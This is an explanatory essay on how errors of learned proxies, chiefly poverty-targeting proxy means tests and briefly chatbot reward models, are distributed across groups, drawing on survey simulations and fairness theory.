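# How the errors of a learned proxy fall on different groups, in poverty targeting and in reward models

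## What a learned proxy is and how its errors are counted

Most low-income countries have no reliable record of what their households earn, because farmers eat part of what they grow, street traders keep no books, and tax files cover mainly the better off. A government that wants to send cash to its poorest citizens therefore has to guess who they are. Since the 1980s, many governments have done this with a formula that predicts how well a household lives from things an official can see or check, such as its roof, its size and whether it owns a refrigerator. A learned proxy is a prediction like this one, used in place of something nobody can observe when the decision has to be made. Reward models, which produce the scores AI companies use to train chatbots, are also learned proxies, because they predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Every learned proxy is wrong for some people,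 and its errors may be more common in some regions, age groups or kinds of household than in others.

Asking people about their income works badly, because applicants have a reason to understate it and officials have little to check the answer against. Grosh and Baker collected examples in *Proxy Means Tests for Targeting Social Programs*, a 1995 World Bank study. Hospital clerks in Belize were supposed to set fees by each patient's earnings, but the income thresholds dated from 1967 and the clerks put nearly everyone in the same low category. In Jamaica's food stamp programme, a social worker visited applicants to see whether their reported income looked plausible. The poorest 40 percent of people received 56 percent of that programme's benefits, compared with the 40 percent they would have received if the stamps had been handed out at random.

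### Objective, label, proxy and rule

The *true objective* is what the decision should achieve, here reaching the poorest people. The *label* is the measured quantity that the model learns to predict. In poverty work it is usually a household's consumption per head. Grosh and Baker counted all spending, plus gifts, home-grown food and the estimated value of living in one's own house. They preferred consumption to income because people hide it less and it varies less from season to season.

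The label can differ from the objective even before a model is trained. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017), in *Reaching Poor People*, compared household wealth with the nutrition of individuals in 30 countries of sub-Saharan Africa. About three-quarters of the underweight women and undernourished children lived outside the poorest fifth of households. A programme that identified the poorest fifth perfectly would still miss them, and an error rate computed against household wealth would not count them as missed.

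The *learned proxy* is the model's prediction of the label, and a *decision rule* turns predictions into a yes or a no. One common rule sets a fixed cutoff and admits everyone whose predicted consumption falls below it. A *quota rule* instead admits a fixed share of people, starting from the lowest prediction. The choice affects the budget because a fixed cutoff can admit more or fewer people than planned. When Grosh and Baker tried fixed cutoffs on Jamaican data, a cutoff meant to admit the poorest 10 percent admitted 18 percent, and one meant to admit the poorest 40 percent admitted 33 percent.

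Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, describe the same parts in symbols. People have observable features *x* and an outcome *y*, and the planner can serve at most a share α of them. If the aim is to serve as many people in need as possible, the best rule is to estimate each person's probability of being in need, given *x*, and serve people from the highest probability down until capacity runs out. Aid programmes often rank people by predicted consumption instead. The two rankings agree if the predictions are equally uncertain for everyone, but can differ otherwise. Of two households predicted to live just above the poverty line, the one with the less certain prediction is more likely to be poor, even if its predicted consumption is slightly higher.

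### Building a proxy means test

A proxy means test, or PMT, starts from a national survey in which interviewers measure consumption in detail for a few thousand households. Grosh and Baker's Jamaican survey of November 1989 covered about 4,000. The analyst then fits a regression, typically of the form

log *c* = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + β*ₖxₖ* + *e*

where *c* is a household's consumption per head, the *x*'s are its observable traits, and *e* is the part of consumption that the traits leave unexplained. The regression chooses the weights β that make the squared *e*'s as small as possible across the survey. Grosh and Leite, in *Defining Eligibility for Social Pensions*, a draft chapter of 2008, used a typical list of traits: the age, sex and education of the household's head, the number of members, children and elderly people, the walls, roof, toilet, water source and cooking fuel, and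 the ownership of items from washing machines to goats. They also included the region and the distance to roads and schools.

Nobody measures consumption outside the survey. An applicant fills in a short form, an official or a computer applies the weights, and the resulting score determines whether the applicant qualifies.

Such formulas vary widely in how much of the variation in consumption they explain. In Jamaica, location alone explained 11 percent. Adding housing raised the figure to 21 percent, then family characteristics raised it to 36 percent and durable goods to 41 percent. The location-only formula selected nobody, because it predicted consumption above the poverty line in every area. This is an extreme case of *shrinkage*, the tendency of predictions to lie closer to the average than the true values do.

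Some programmes need a version that works with pencil and paper. Kshirsagar, Ramanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Household poverty classification in data-scarce environments*, built one for Zambia with ten questions. They labelled each household poor or not poor, so they used logistic regression, which predicts a probability, and rounded its weights to whole points. A thatched roof earns 0 points, iron sheets 7, and cement or asbestos 10. The interviewer adds up the points to get a total from 0 to 100 and looks up the matching probability of poverty in a printed table.

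The method came from Latin America. Chile began in 1980 with the Ficha CAS, a form on which social workers scored fourteen items. Cooking with gas or electricity earned 4 points, coal or paraffin 2, and wood none. A later evaluation found that because the formula was public, applicants knew which answers to bribe social workers to falsify. Chile kept the exact weights of the next version secret. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022) lists Colombia (1994), Mexico (1997) and Costa Rica (1999) among the other early adopters. In an early systematic test, Grosh and Baker simulated the approach on data from Jamaica, Bolivia and Peru. They concluded that the formulas missed many poor people but still reduced poverty more than an equal payment to everyone, because much less money went to people who were not poor.

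Estimates of how widely PMTs are used depend on whether one counts countries or programmes. *Beyond the World Bank* (2024), published by the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group that monitors the Bank, reports that more than 50 countries have social registries, shared databases from which several programmes can draw recipients, and that most of these use PMTs. Grosh and colleagues found that, of nearly 2,000 programmes whose selection methods they knew, about 40 percent assessed individual households, and 31 percent of those used a PMT, or roughly one programme in eight overall. The two counts are compatible because a single registry may serve many programmes and because the programme count includes schemes such as school meals and old-age pensions.

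### Scores from phone records and from preferences

Phone-based prediction can keep the same label but replace the form with phone records. Researchers survey a sample of mobile subscribers and link the answers to the phone company's records. They then compute features from each subscriber's records, often hundreds of them, such as the number and timing of calls, the number of different contacts, the number of cell towers the phone connects to, and the amount of airtime bought. They train a machine-learning model, commonly one that combines many small decision trees, to find patterns associated with low consumption. The model can then score every subscriber without a visit or an interview.

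The World Bank attributes the recent growth of such methods to more data, better computation and the urgency of COVID-19, when about 1.7 billion people in low- and middle-income countries received emergency assistance, over half for the first time. Togo's Novissi programme is the best-known case. Phone-based methods are fast, but they give no score to people without a phone, and their scores are hard to understand. A household can see why a thatched roof counts towards aid, but can hardly see why the timing of its calls does.

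A reward model learns from comparisons, with no measured amount behind them. A person, or another AI system, reads a prompt with two candidate answers and marks the better one. The usual way to turn these marks into scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired contests from the 1950s. It gives each answer a score *r* and sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*_A) / [exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B)]

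The probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent with a lead of one point, and 88 percent with a lead of two. In a reward model, a neural network reads the prompt and the answer and produces the score *r*. Training adjusts the network so that the formula gives high probability to the choices the judges made, by maximizing the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt would change nothing, so reward scores have no natural cutoff comparable to a poverty line. The ordinary version also fits one score for all judges. If 70 percent of them prefer answer A and 30 percent prefer B, the best-fitting gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points in A's favour. A developer who trains a chatbot on that score pushes it towards A for everybody.

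The same four parts apply to a reward model: the objective is answers that users value, the label is a judge's choice, the proxy is the score, and the rule is to train or select for high scores. The two cases differ in *optimization pressure*, meaning how strongly outputs or behaviour are chosen for a high proxy score. A PMT sorts households that already exist, though some may adjust their answers. Training changes the chatbot over many rounds so that it produces whatever scores well.

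### Counting the mistakes

For a poverty programme the basic measures need only a few counts. Some poor people are selected (reached) and some are not (missed), and some of those selected are not poor. Then:

- exclusion error = poor people missed ÷ all poor people
- recall = poor people reached ÷ all poor people = 1 − exclusion error
- inclusion error = non-poor people selected ÷ all people selected
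- parity gap of a group = (members selected ÷ all members) − (poor members ÷ all members)

Grosh and Baker called exclusion error "undercoverage" and inclusion error "leakage".

When the quota equals the number of poor people, the overall exclusion and inclusion errors are always equal. Each poor person who is missed leaves a place that goes to someone who is not poor, so the two counts match. The rates match too, because the exclusion error is a share of the poor, the inclusion error is a share of those selected, and the two groups are the same size.

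With a fixed cutoff, the number of people selected can differ from the number who are poor, which makes the two errors unequal. In Jamaica, 30 percent of people were poor but the fullest formula selected only 26.9 percent. Its exclusion error was 41.0 percent and its inclusion error was 34.2 percent. Per hundred people, it missed about 12.3 who were poor and selected about 9.2 who were not, and the difference of 3.1 is the shortfall in programme size. Programme size can largely determine the exclusion error. Grosh and colleagues point out that if 40 percent of a population is poor and a programme covers only 20 percent, its exclusion error must be at least 50 percent, even with flawless predictions.

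Readers also have to check what an author divides by. Grosh and Leite divided the number of wrongly selected households by the number of non-poor households. For the Kyrgyz Republic, with the poorest fifth as the target, their baseline formula had an exclusion error of 40.6 percent and an inclusion error of 10.3 percent. Both figures describe about 8 households in every 100, but the inclusion error is a smaller percentage because there are four times as many non-poor households as poor ones. As a share of the households selected, it would also be about 40 percent. Brown and colleagues wrote that their tests counted "40 percent of nonpoor households" as poor, but this figure is almost certainly a share of the households selected. With a fifth of households poor, a universal payment would have an inclusion error of 80 percent by that measure, and they reported that PMTs could at least halve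 the inclusion error in most countries.

These overall rates don't measure how the errors are divided between groups. In the example below, 200 of 1,000 people are poor, the quota is 200, and both groups have a poverty rate of 20 percent.

| | Group X | Group Y | Everyone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Members | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Poor | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Selected | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Poor and selected | 84 | 36 | 120 |
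| Poor but missed | 36 | 44 | 80 |
| Selected but not poor | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Exclusion error | 30% | 55% | 40% |
| Inclusion error | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Parity gap (percentage points) | +3.3 | −5.0 | 0 |

A poor person in Y is nearly twice as likely to be wrongly excluded as a poor person in X. The overall figure of 40 percent does not show this difference. The inclusion error is the same in both groups, so an auditor who checked only whether recipients were poor would not find it either.

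The parity gap does show the imbalance: X has 20 more places than poor people, and Y has 20 fewer. But it depends only on the totals, not on who gets the places. If the programme moved 20 places from X to Y and gave them all to people in Y who are not poor, both gaps would be zero, but Y's exclusion error would still be 55 percent.

These measures cover only selection. *End-to-end coverage* is the share of intended recipients who receive the benefit after every step, including registration and payment. If a quarter of the 120 poor people selected in the example never received their money, coverage would be 45 percent, although the formula's recall is 60 percent. People can also drop out before the formula is applied. When Chile used the Ficha CAS to allocate school lunches in the early 1980s, only about 55 percent of the pupils had been assessed.

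## Why prediction errors gather in some groups

In the example of groups X and Y, the formula missed 30 percent of the poor in one group and 55 percent in the other. An ordinary regression produces such a gap whenever it predicts consumption better in one group than in another, even without prejudice or mistakes in the survey. Missing features, scarce data and the choice of loss function can widen the gap. These mechanisms operate even when the labels are right, and labels that measure the wrong thing cause further errors.

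### Why the poorest look richer than they are

Let *Y* be a household's log consumption, μ the average of *Y* over all households, and *Ŷ* the regression's prediction of *Y*. The prediction errors cancel out among households with the same features, but not among households with the same true consumption. For example, some families of six under thatched roofs consume more than predicted and others consume less, so the prediction is right on average for these families.

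A fitted regression leaves errors that have no correlation with its own predictions, since otherwise a change in the weights would reduce the errors further. It follows that Cov(*Ŷ*, *Y*) = Var(*Ŷ*). R² is the share of the variance in consumption that the predictions account for, so Var(*Ŷ*) = R² × Var(*Y*). The line that best relates predictions to true values has a slope of Cov(*Ŷ*, *Y*) / Var(*Y*), which is therefore R², and it passes through the mean:

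E(*Ŷ* | *Y* = *y*) = μ + R²(*y* − μ)

Lee and Chen (2026) give a version of this derivation in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* and argue that researchers often overlook the result. The formula is exact when consumption and the features are jointly normal. Otherwise, it is the best straight-line approximation.

Suppose R² is 0.5. A household 1.5 standard deviations below the mean is poorer than about 93 percent of the population, but its prediction is on average only 0.75 standard deviations below the mean. If the poorest fifth of the population falls below the poverty line, the line is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so the formula typically places this household above it. The poorest include many families who are poorer than their possessions suggest, such as one that still owns a refrigerator after its main earner has died.

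Under a fixed cutoff, shrinkage alone excludes poor people. A quota rule avoids this because it uses only the ranking, which stays the same when every prediction is pulled towards the mean by the same factor. Groups still fare differently under a quota if their predictions shrink by different factors or towards different means.

### A group that is harder to predict

Suppose two groups, A and B, are the same size, and log consumption follows the same standard normal distribution in each. The poorest 20 percent of each group count as poor. The features explain 60 percent of the variance in log consumption in A but only 30 percent in B, perhaps because B's members live in similar houses whatever they earn. In both groups the predictions are calibrated, meaning that if we take all the households with a given prediction, their average log consumption equals that prediction.

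The predictions have a standard deviation of √0.6 (0.77) in A and √0.3 (0.55) in B. The programme selects the lowest 20 percent of all predictions, so the cutoff is −0.55. About 24 percent of A falls below it, compared with 16 percent of B. The exclusion error is about 31 percent in A and 61 percent in B, although the two groups are equally poor. The formula misses more of B's poor members because it rarely has enough information to give anyone in B a very low prediction.

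Ranking households by predicted consumption makes B's shortfall larger than it needs to be. At the cutoff for predicted consumption, a household in B has a 36 percent chance of being poor and a household in A has a 32 percent chance, because B's predictions are less certain. If the programme ranked households by their probability of being poor, it would select about 22 percent of A and 18 percent of B. Those shares are closer to the true poverty rates, but B's is still too low.

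Economists worked out this mathematics for hiring. Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, considered employers who see an imperfect test score and also know the applicant's group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated the model. A test score *y* equals true skill *q* plus noise, and the employer's best estimate of skill is

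*q̂* = (1 − γ)*a* + γ*y*

where *a* is the average skill in the applicant's group and γ is the reliability of the test, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences in skill. Workers whose true skill is *q* receive an average estimate of (1 − γ)*a* + γ*q*. This is the shrinkage formula again, with γ in place of R².

Phelps mostly assumed that the test was more reliable for Black workers than for white ones. Aigner and Cain found this implausible, because college admission tests had predicted the grades of Black students less well than those of white students. They also objected that unequal reliability need not lower a group's average pay. If employers hire everyone and pay each worker according to estimated skill, strong workers in the poorly measured group earn too little and weak ones earn too much, and these errors offset each other.

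The offset disappears when employers hire only from the top. In Aigner and Cain's extreme case, the two groups are equally skilled, but the test measures skill perfectly for white workers and not at all for Black workers. Employers who hire only workers they estimate to be above average then hire half of the white workers and none of the Black workers. An aid programme selects in the same way from the bottom of the scale. Aigner and Cain doubted that such models explained much real discrimination in pay, partly because large gaps would create a market for better tests. That argument is weak for aid, because a government loses no profit when it misses a poor family.

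The imbalance grows as places become scarcer. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a 1996 model by Cornell and Welch in which employers receive more signals about candidates from one group. As the number of candidates per job grows, the probability that this group takes every job approaches one. In the example of A and B, a quota of 5 percent instead of 20 would select 7.8 percent of A and 2.2 percent of B, so A would receive more than three-quarters of the places.

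### How raw scores reverse the direction

The poorly measured group loses only if the scores are already adjusted for their uncertainty. Suppose instead that the programme ranks households by a raw score equal to true log consumption plus random noise, as a single hurried interview might produce. With the same reliabilities as before, 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B, the scores have standard deviations of 1.29 in A and 1.83 in B. B now has more of the extreme values, so a quota for the lowest scores favours B.

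| Ranking rule | A selected | B selected | Exclusion error, A | Exclusion error, B | Exclusion error, overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Calibrated predictions | 24% | 16% | 31% | 61% | 46% |
| Equal share of each group | 20% | 20% | 38% | 54% | 46% |
| Raw scores | 16% | 24% | 46% | 47% | 47% |

The overall exclusion error hardly changes from row to row, so a designer who looked only at that column would see little reason to prefer one rule over another. But the choice matters a great deal to B's poor members. Raw scores happen to give the two groups almost the same exclusion error here, but they do so by giving B many places that go to people who are not poor. The non-poor make up about 56 percent of B's recipients, compared with about a third of A's.

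Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, proved two opposite results for normally distributed qualities. When a decision maker selects fewer than half of the candidates by raw estimates, the group with noisier estimates gets the higher selection rate. When the decision maker knows the noise in each group and ranks candidates by their expected true quality, the same group gets the lower rate. Both results reverse if more than half of the candidates are selected, because the decision is then effectively about whom to reject. They also proved that equal selection rates always raise the average quality of the people selected, compared with selection by raw estimates. If the decision maker already ranks by expected quality, equal rates can only lower that average, though the loss is too small to show in the table.

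An auditor therefore needs to know which kind of score a system produces before guessing whom it harms, and the same applies when a developer uses a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of many answers. Some statistical corrections turn one kind of score into the other. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, undo shrinkage in satellite-based wealth predictions by subtracting a constant and dividing by the estimated shrinkage factor. This correction suits its intended purpose, which is measuring the average effects of aid projects. If everyone has the same factor, it does not change which households a programme chooses. If an analyst estimated a separate factor for each group, it would turn calibrated predictions into raw scores and move the programme from the top row of the table to the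 bottom one.

Noise also affects the size of payments. In *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, Yamin (2026) studied a government that gives each household the amount it appears to lack. If the government treats its estimates as exact, the largest payments go to households whose estimates are very low partly by chance. Yamin proved that this rule is inadmissible, meaning that another rule does at least as well whatever the true incomes are, and better for some possible incomes. His alternative replaces each estimated shortfall with its expected value, given how precise the household's estimate is. In simulations with surveys from nine African countries, it reached about 1.8 times as many poor people on the same budget, using the same consumption predictions. Part of that gain comes from spreading the money more widely, which a programme with one flat payment cannot do. The method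 also discounts imprecise estimates more heavily, so it can reduce payments to very poor households in a group that the survey measures badly.

### Missing features, thin data and average fit

When one group is harder to predict than another, its errors are more widely spread. A feature missing from the form can instead make predictions for a whole group too high or too low on average. Suppose two equally large groups have the same houses and goods, but only one receives money from relatives abroad. If the form has no question about remittances, the formula gives matching households in the two groups the same prediction. If remittances raise log consumption by 0.4, the predictions are on average 0.2 too high for the group without remittances and 0.2 too low for the group with them. Interviewing more households would not reduce these errors, but adding a question about remittances would.

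Both mechanisms operate at once in poverty maps made from satellite images. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, traced errors between town and country to two sources. Predictions of wealth in poor rural areas were too high because they shrank towards the national average, which steered aid away from the countryside. The images also mainly distinguished built-up land from open land, so the model could mistake poor urban districts for richer ones, which steered aid away from the towns. The two errors partly offset each other in the totals, so a small net imbalance between town and country can hide large errors about particular places.

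Thin representation in the training data causes errors for a group in two ways. First, as Emelianov and colleagues point out, sampling noise makes estimates vary more for a group with fewer past cases. Second, the weights in a pooled regression mostly reflect the majority. Suppose that log consumption is 0.30 higher for farmers who own a motorcycle than for farmers who don't, but is the same for fishers with and without one. If farmers make up 90 percent of the survey, fishers make up the rest, and motorcycles are equally common in both groups, the fitted weight is 0.27. The formula then overestimates the consumption of fishers who own a motorcycle. A larger sample with the same share of fishers would only estimate the 0.27 more precisely. To correct the error, the analyst has to let the weight differ between the groups, and needs enough fishers in the survey to estimate theirs.

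Models make larger errors on rare values, as they do on rare groups. Pettersson and colleagues give the example of a place whose true wealth score is 80. If the model saw that score once in training and scores near 70 thousands of times, its prediction moves towards 70, because that keeps the expected error small.

The loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, determines how much such errors count. In ordinary regression, lowering the predictions of the poorest would also lower those of better-off households with similar roofs and goods, and the average squared error would rise. Training can penalize errors in the tail directly. Pettersson and colleagues describe a loss developed by Ratledge and co-authors:

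loss = average squared error + λ × max over *j* of (*B_j*)²

Here *B_j* is the average of prediction minus truth in the *j*-th fifth of the true wealth distribution, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The worst-fitted fifth, often the poorest, then influences the whole model. The penalty applies to fifths of the wealth distribution, not to social groups, so the model could still predict badly for a small group within a fifth that it fits well on average.

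The prediction method matters too, though less than the input data. Verme (2025), in *Predicting Poverty*, compared eight models on an artificial dataset in which every income was known. Plain regression did poorly far from the middle of the income distribution. Random forests, which average many decision trees, did better there, but the best model depended on the poverty line and the weight given to each kind of error. When Verme cut the features down to sex, marital status and urban residence, the regression's R² fell from 0.33 to 0.12 and the differences between the models almost disappeared. After careful tuning, the machine-learning models all classified 70 to 80 percent of households correctly, and Verme concluded that the input variables seemed to be the remaining limit. Changing the loss or the algorithm can therefore move errors between groups, but it cannot make up for missing information.

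### Why the fairness criteria conflict

A programme can shift errors from one group to another, so it needs a standard for how to distribute them. Three standards sound reasonable: people with the same score should be equally likely to be poor, whatever their group (calibration); error rates should be equal across groups; and the programme should select the same share of each group (demographic parity). No realistic formula can meet all three standards when the share of people who are poor (the base rate) differs between groups.

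The conflict became well known through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Journalists showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Other analysts replied that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of rearrest in both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that both findings can be, and usually will be, true of the same tool.

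A simplified version of the argument takes a few lines. Let each person's score be an estimated probability of being poor. Suppose that the average score is *s*₁ among poor people and *s*₀ among everyone else, and that these averages are the same in both groups, which is the equivalent of equal error rates for scores. In a group where a share *b* is poor, the average score is *bs*₁ + (1 − *b*)*s*₀. Calibration requires this to equal *b*, so that

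*b*(1 − *s*₁) = (1 − *b*)*s*₀

Many pairs of *s*₁ and *s*₀ satisfy this for a single value of *b*. If the two groups have different values of *b*, only perfect prediction, with *s*₁ = 1 and *s*₀ = 0, satisfies it for both. For example, if the base rates are 40 and 20 percent, and the average scores in both groups are 0.6 for the poor and 0.2 for the rest, the group averages are 0.36 and 0.28. The scores therefore understate poverty in the poorer group and overstate it in the other.

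Equal base rates make it possible for predictions to be calibrated and have equal error rates across groups, but they don't make it likely. Groups A and B had equal base rates and calibrated predictions, yet the exclusion error was 31 percent in A and 61 percent in B. Discarding information about A until its predictions were as inaccurate as B's would equalize the errors, but it would help nobody in A and would miss more poor people overall.

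Demographic parity conflicts with the other standards. The share of a group that is both poor and selected equals the share selected times the share of those selected who are poor. It also equals the base rate times recall. If a programme selects equal shares of two groups with different base rates, as demographic parity requires, then recall or the inclusion error must differ between them.

The parity gap avoids this particular conflict because it compares the share of a group selected with that group's own poverty rate. With base rates of 40 and 20 percent, a programme could have no parity gap, and in both groups it could reach 60 percent of the poor while 40 percent of recipients were non-poor. It would still select 27 percent of the non-poor in the poorer group and 10 percent in the other. This kind of error is less harmful in an aid programme, where it gives money to someone who is not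 quite poor enough, than in a bail decision, where it keeps a harmless person in jail. There is therefore a good case for tolerating this inequality and giving priority to reducing exclusion errors.

### Why removing the group variable does not help

A common response is to leave ethnicity, sex or region out of the formula, so that it treats everyone alike. Suppose two groups are equally large, and log consumption has a standard deviation of 1 in each, with an average of −0.5 in one and +0.5 in the other. With a poverty line at −1, 31 percent of the poorer group and 7 percent of the better-off group are poor. The other features explain half of the variance within each group and are unrelated to group membership. The quota equals the total number of poor people.

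| Exclusion error | Poorer group | Better-off group | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Formula includes the group | 31% | 73% | 39% |
| Formula omits the group | 55% | 26% | 50% |

Leaving the variable out reverses the gap and misses more poor people in total. The errors now hurt the poorer group, because the formula overestimates its members' consumption. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes the same effect in criminal justice. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates their risk. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate scores for women. In practice, the other features usually give some information about the group, as a roof does about the region, so the formula falls somewhere between the two rows, at a point nobody chose.

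Including the variable also disadvantages poor people in the better-off group. If two households both have a true log consumption of −1.5, the model predicts −1.0 on average for the one in the poorer group and −0.5 for the one in the better-off group, because each prediction shrinks towards the average of its own group. This happens even though each prediction is the best available. Aigner and Cain found the same effect in their model of wages, where a worker from the group with the lower average skill earns less than an equally skilled worker from the other group.

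Corbett-Davies and Goel accept such gaps in many settings. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using the group variable if it helps, and applying one threshold to everyone. Error rates then differ between groups because the distribution of risk differs, a problem known as infra-marginality, and equalising the rates means deliberately misclassifying some people. They also warn that calibration alone guarantees little, since a bank could judge applicants only by their neighbourhood, ignore their incomes, and turn down creditworthy people in poor areas using perfectly calibrated scores.

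Their recommendation is strongest when the estimates are good. In the example above, a single threshold leaves out nearly three-quarters of the poor in the better-off group, mainly because the features explain only half of the variance. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, a classifier departs less from a single threshold on people's true probabilities as its accuracy rises, and that this holds for each group separately. Better information about the members of a badly predicted group can therefore reduce errors that a different threshold would only shift to other people.

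## Survey simulations of proxy means tests

Groups A and B were invented. To measure the errors of a real formula, researchers need households whose consumption they know, so they go back to the national surveys. In a survey simulation, they fit a PMT to one part of a survey and use it to predict consumption in the rest. They then select households by a cutoff or a quota, using only the predictions, as an official would, and compare the selection with the consumption that interviewers recorded.

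Nobody applies for a programme in a survey simulation, so it isolates the formula's own error. It leaves out poor people who never hear of the programme, applicants who hide assets such as a television, and officials who fill in the form wrongly. It also leaves out anyone the survey missed. Kidd and Wylde (2011), in *Targeting the Poorest*, a study for the Australian aid agency, point out that these can include very poor households and people who are temporarily away, such as migrants. The recorded consumption also contains errors, and Gazeaud, in *A very poor means test?*, asks whether these make simulated PMTs look better than real ones.

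Many studies test a formula on the same households they used to fit it. Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias (2017), in *Exclusion by design*, warn that this understates the formula's errors, because the weights also fit chance features of that sample. The understatement is usually small when thousands of households determine a few dozen weights, and larger in small samples.

### Errors in nine African countries

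The best-known simulation, *A Poor Means Test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle 2016), covers Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana, Malawi, Mali, Niger, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda. It used World Bank surveys of 2,650 to 10,265 households per country, and fitted and tested each formula on the full survey. Its basic PMT used traits of the house, the family and the region, but no household assets. This PMT explained an average of 53 percent of the variation in log consumption, ranging from 32 percent in Ethiopia to 64 percent in Burkina Faso.

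They set two poverty lines in each country, one with the poorest 20 percent of people below it and one with the poorest 40 percent. The higher line is close to the international one of $1.90 a day, below which about 43 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa lived in 2013. When they used the lower line as a fixed cutoff, the formula missed 81 percent of the poor, and 48 percent of the people it selected were not poor. The exclusion error ranged from 55 percent in Nigeria to 100 percent in Mali, where the only household the formula placed below the line was not poor. At the higher line, the exclusion error averaged 36 percent and the inclusion error 31 percent.

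Shrinkage accounts for much of the difference between the two lines. For the poorest fifth of households, predicted consumption ranged from about 1.45 times actual consumption in Burkina Faso to 2.1 times in Mali (average errors in log consumption of 0.37 and 0.73). So few predictions fell below the lower line that the formula selected only 8 percent of people, although 20 percent were poor. A programme of that size would miss at least 60 percent of the poor even if everyone it selected were poor. With a quota of 20 percent, the same formula missed 51 percent of the poor, compared with 80 percent for random selection.

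A fixed cutoff can make simulated errors misleading, as happened in Pakistan. World Bank analysts reported that a PMT aimed at the poorest 10 percent of the population would exclude 88 percent of them. Kidd and Wylde noticed that the cutoff behind this figure selected only 2.4 percent of the population, so even a perfect formula would have missed 76 percent of the target group. With a full quota of 10 percent, the error was about 67 percent. Kidd and Wylde argue that simulations should always use quotas, because a programme with money for 10 percent of the population would normally enrol that many. This is right for programmes that fill a set number of places, but some governments apply a fixed cutoff score, and the larger errors are the relevant ones for them.

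Kidd and Wylde ran quota simulations for Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka. The formulas missed 57 to 71 percent of the target group at a quota of 10 percent, and 44 to 55 percent at a quota of 20 percent, close to the African average of 51 percent. They missed 35 to 43 percent in Bangladesh and Indonesia at a quota of 30 percent.

Published averages for the nine African countries differ. Brown and colleagues rounded the exclusion error to 80 percent in their 2017 summary. Yamin quotes an inclusion error of about 37 percent and an exclusion error of about 72 percent from the journal version, *A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018). The 72 percent is very unlikely to refer to the higher poverty line, where the exclusion error was 36 percent. The most likely explanation is a different way of averaging. At the lower line, the simple average of the nine countries'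 exclusion errors is 79 percent, but weighting them by population gives about 73 percent, because Nigeria has by far the most people and the lowest error.

### A more generous cutoff

Brown and colleagues also tried methods that focus more on the poor. Ordinary regression predicts the average consumption of households with given traits. Quantile regression predicts the level below which a chosen share of those households fall. If the chosen share is 20 percent, the prediction lies below the poverty line whenever at least 20 percent of such households are poor, whereas ordinary regression puts them below the line only when roughly half are poor. A third method fits an ordinary regression to poor households alone. The table gives the results for the lower poverty line. The shares selected by the two alternative methods were calculated from their error rates.

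| Method and rule | Selected | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary regression, fixed cutoff | 8% | 81% | 48% |
| Quantile regression, fixed cutoff | about 42% | 19% | 62% |
| Regression on the poor only, fixed cutoff | about 91% | 0.4% | 78% |
| Ordinary regression, quota | 20% | 51% | 51% |
| Quantile regression, quota | 20% | 51% | 51% |
| Regression on the poor only, quota | 20% | 66% | 66% |

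Quantile regression cuts the exclusion error from 81 to 19 percent by selecting about five times as many people. When both methods select 20 percent of people, they miss the same share of the poor. Its advantage therefore comes from a more generous cutoff, not from distinguishing poor households more accurately. Fitting the regression to poor households alone makes the ranking worse, because the model never learns how they differ from other households.

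Brown and colleagues improved the ranking a little by nearly doubling the number of traits. They added the water source, electricity, crowding and household assets, and the error under the 20 percent quota fell from 51 to 46 percent. Adding data on food shortages and recent shocks, such as droughts, made almost no further difference. They also tried predicting whether a household was poor instead of how much it consumed. This raised the errors substantially, probably because a yes-or-no label discards information about how far each household is from the poverty line.

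### Which poor households the formulas miss

The poorest households are the hardest to identify. In Kidd and Wylde's simulations, lowering the quota from 20 to 10 percent raised the error from 46 to 61 percent in Bangladesh and from 55 to 71 percent in Indonesia. The predictions for very poor households are so close together that small differences in possessions determine which of them get a place.

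Wrongly excluded households lose their places mostly to people who are only somewhat better off. Kidd and colleagues simulated a programme that used a proxy means test to select a fifth of households in Rwanda, and found that about 75 percent of those selected were among the poorest 40 percent. A lottery would draw only 40 percent of its winners from that group, so Kidd and colleagues go too far in thinking it reasonable to call the test a lottery, as many excluded families do. They also object that the programme would miss 63 percent of the poorest 40 percent, but any programme of this size would miss at least 50 percent of them.

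Whether a formula neglects small, elderly households or large families depends partly on how the label treats children. Consumption per head counts a baby as needing as much as an adult. Kidd and Wylde give the example of two adults and four children who consume $1,200 a year between them, or $200 each. If each child is given half the weight of an adult, the family counts as four adults and consumes $300 for each. The family is then richer than an elderly couple who consume $500 a year, or $250 each, although it is poorer per head. Kidd and Wylde also cite research on seven countries in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, where elderly people looked better off than average and households with more than two children looked poorer. A small change in these weights reversed the order.

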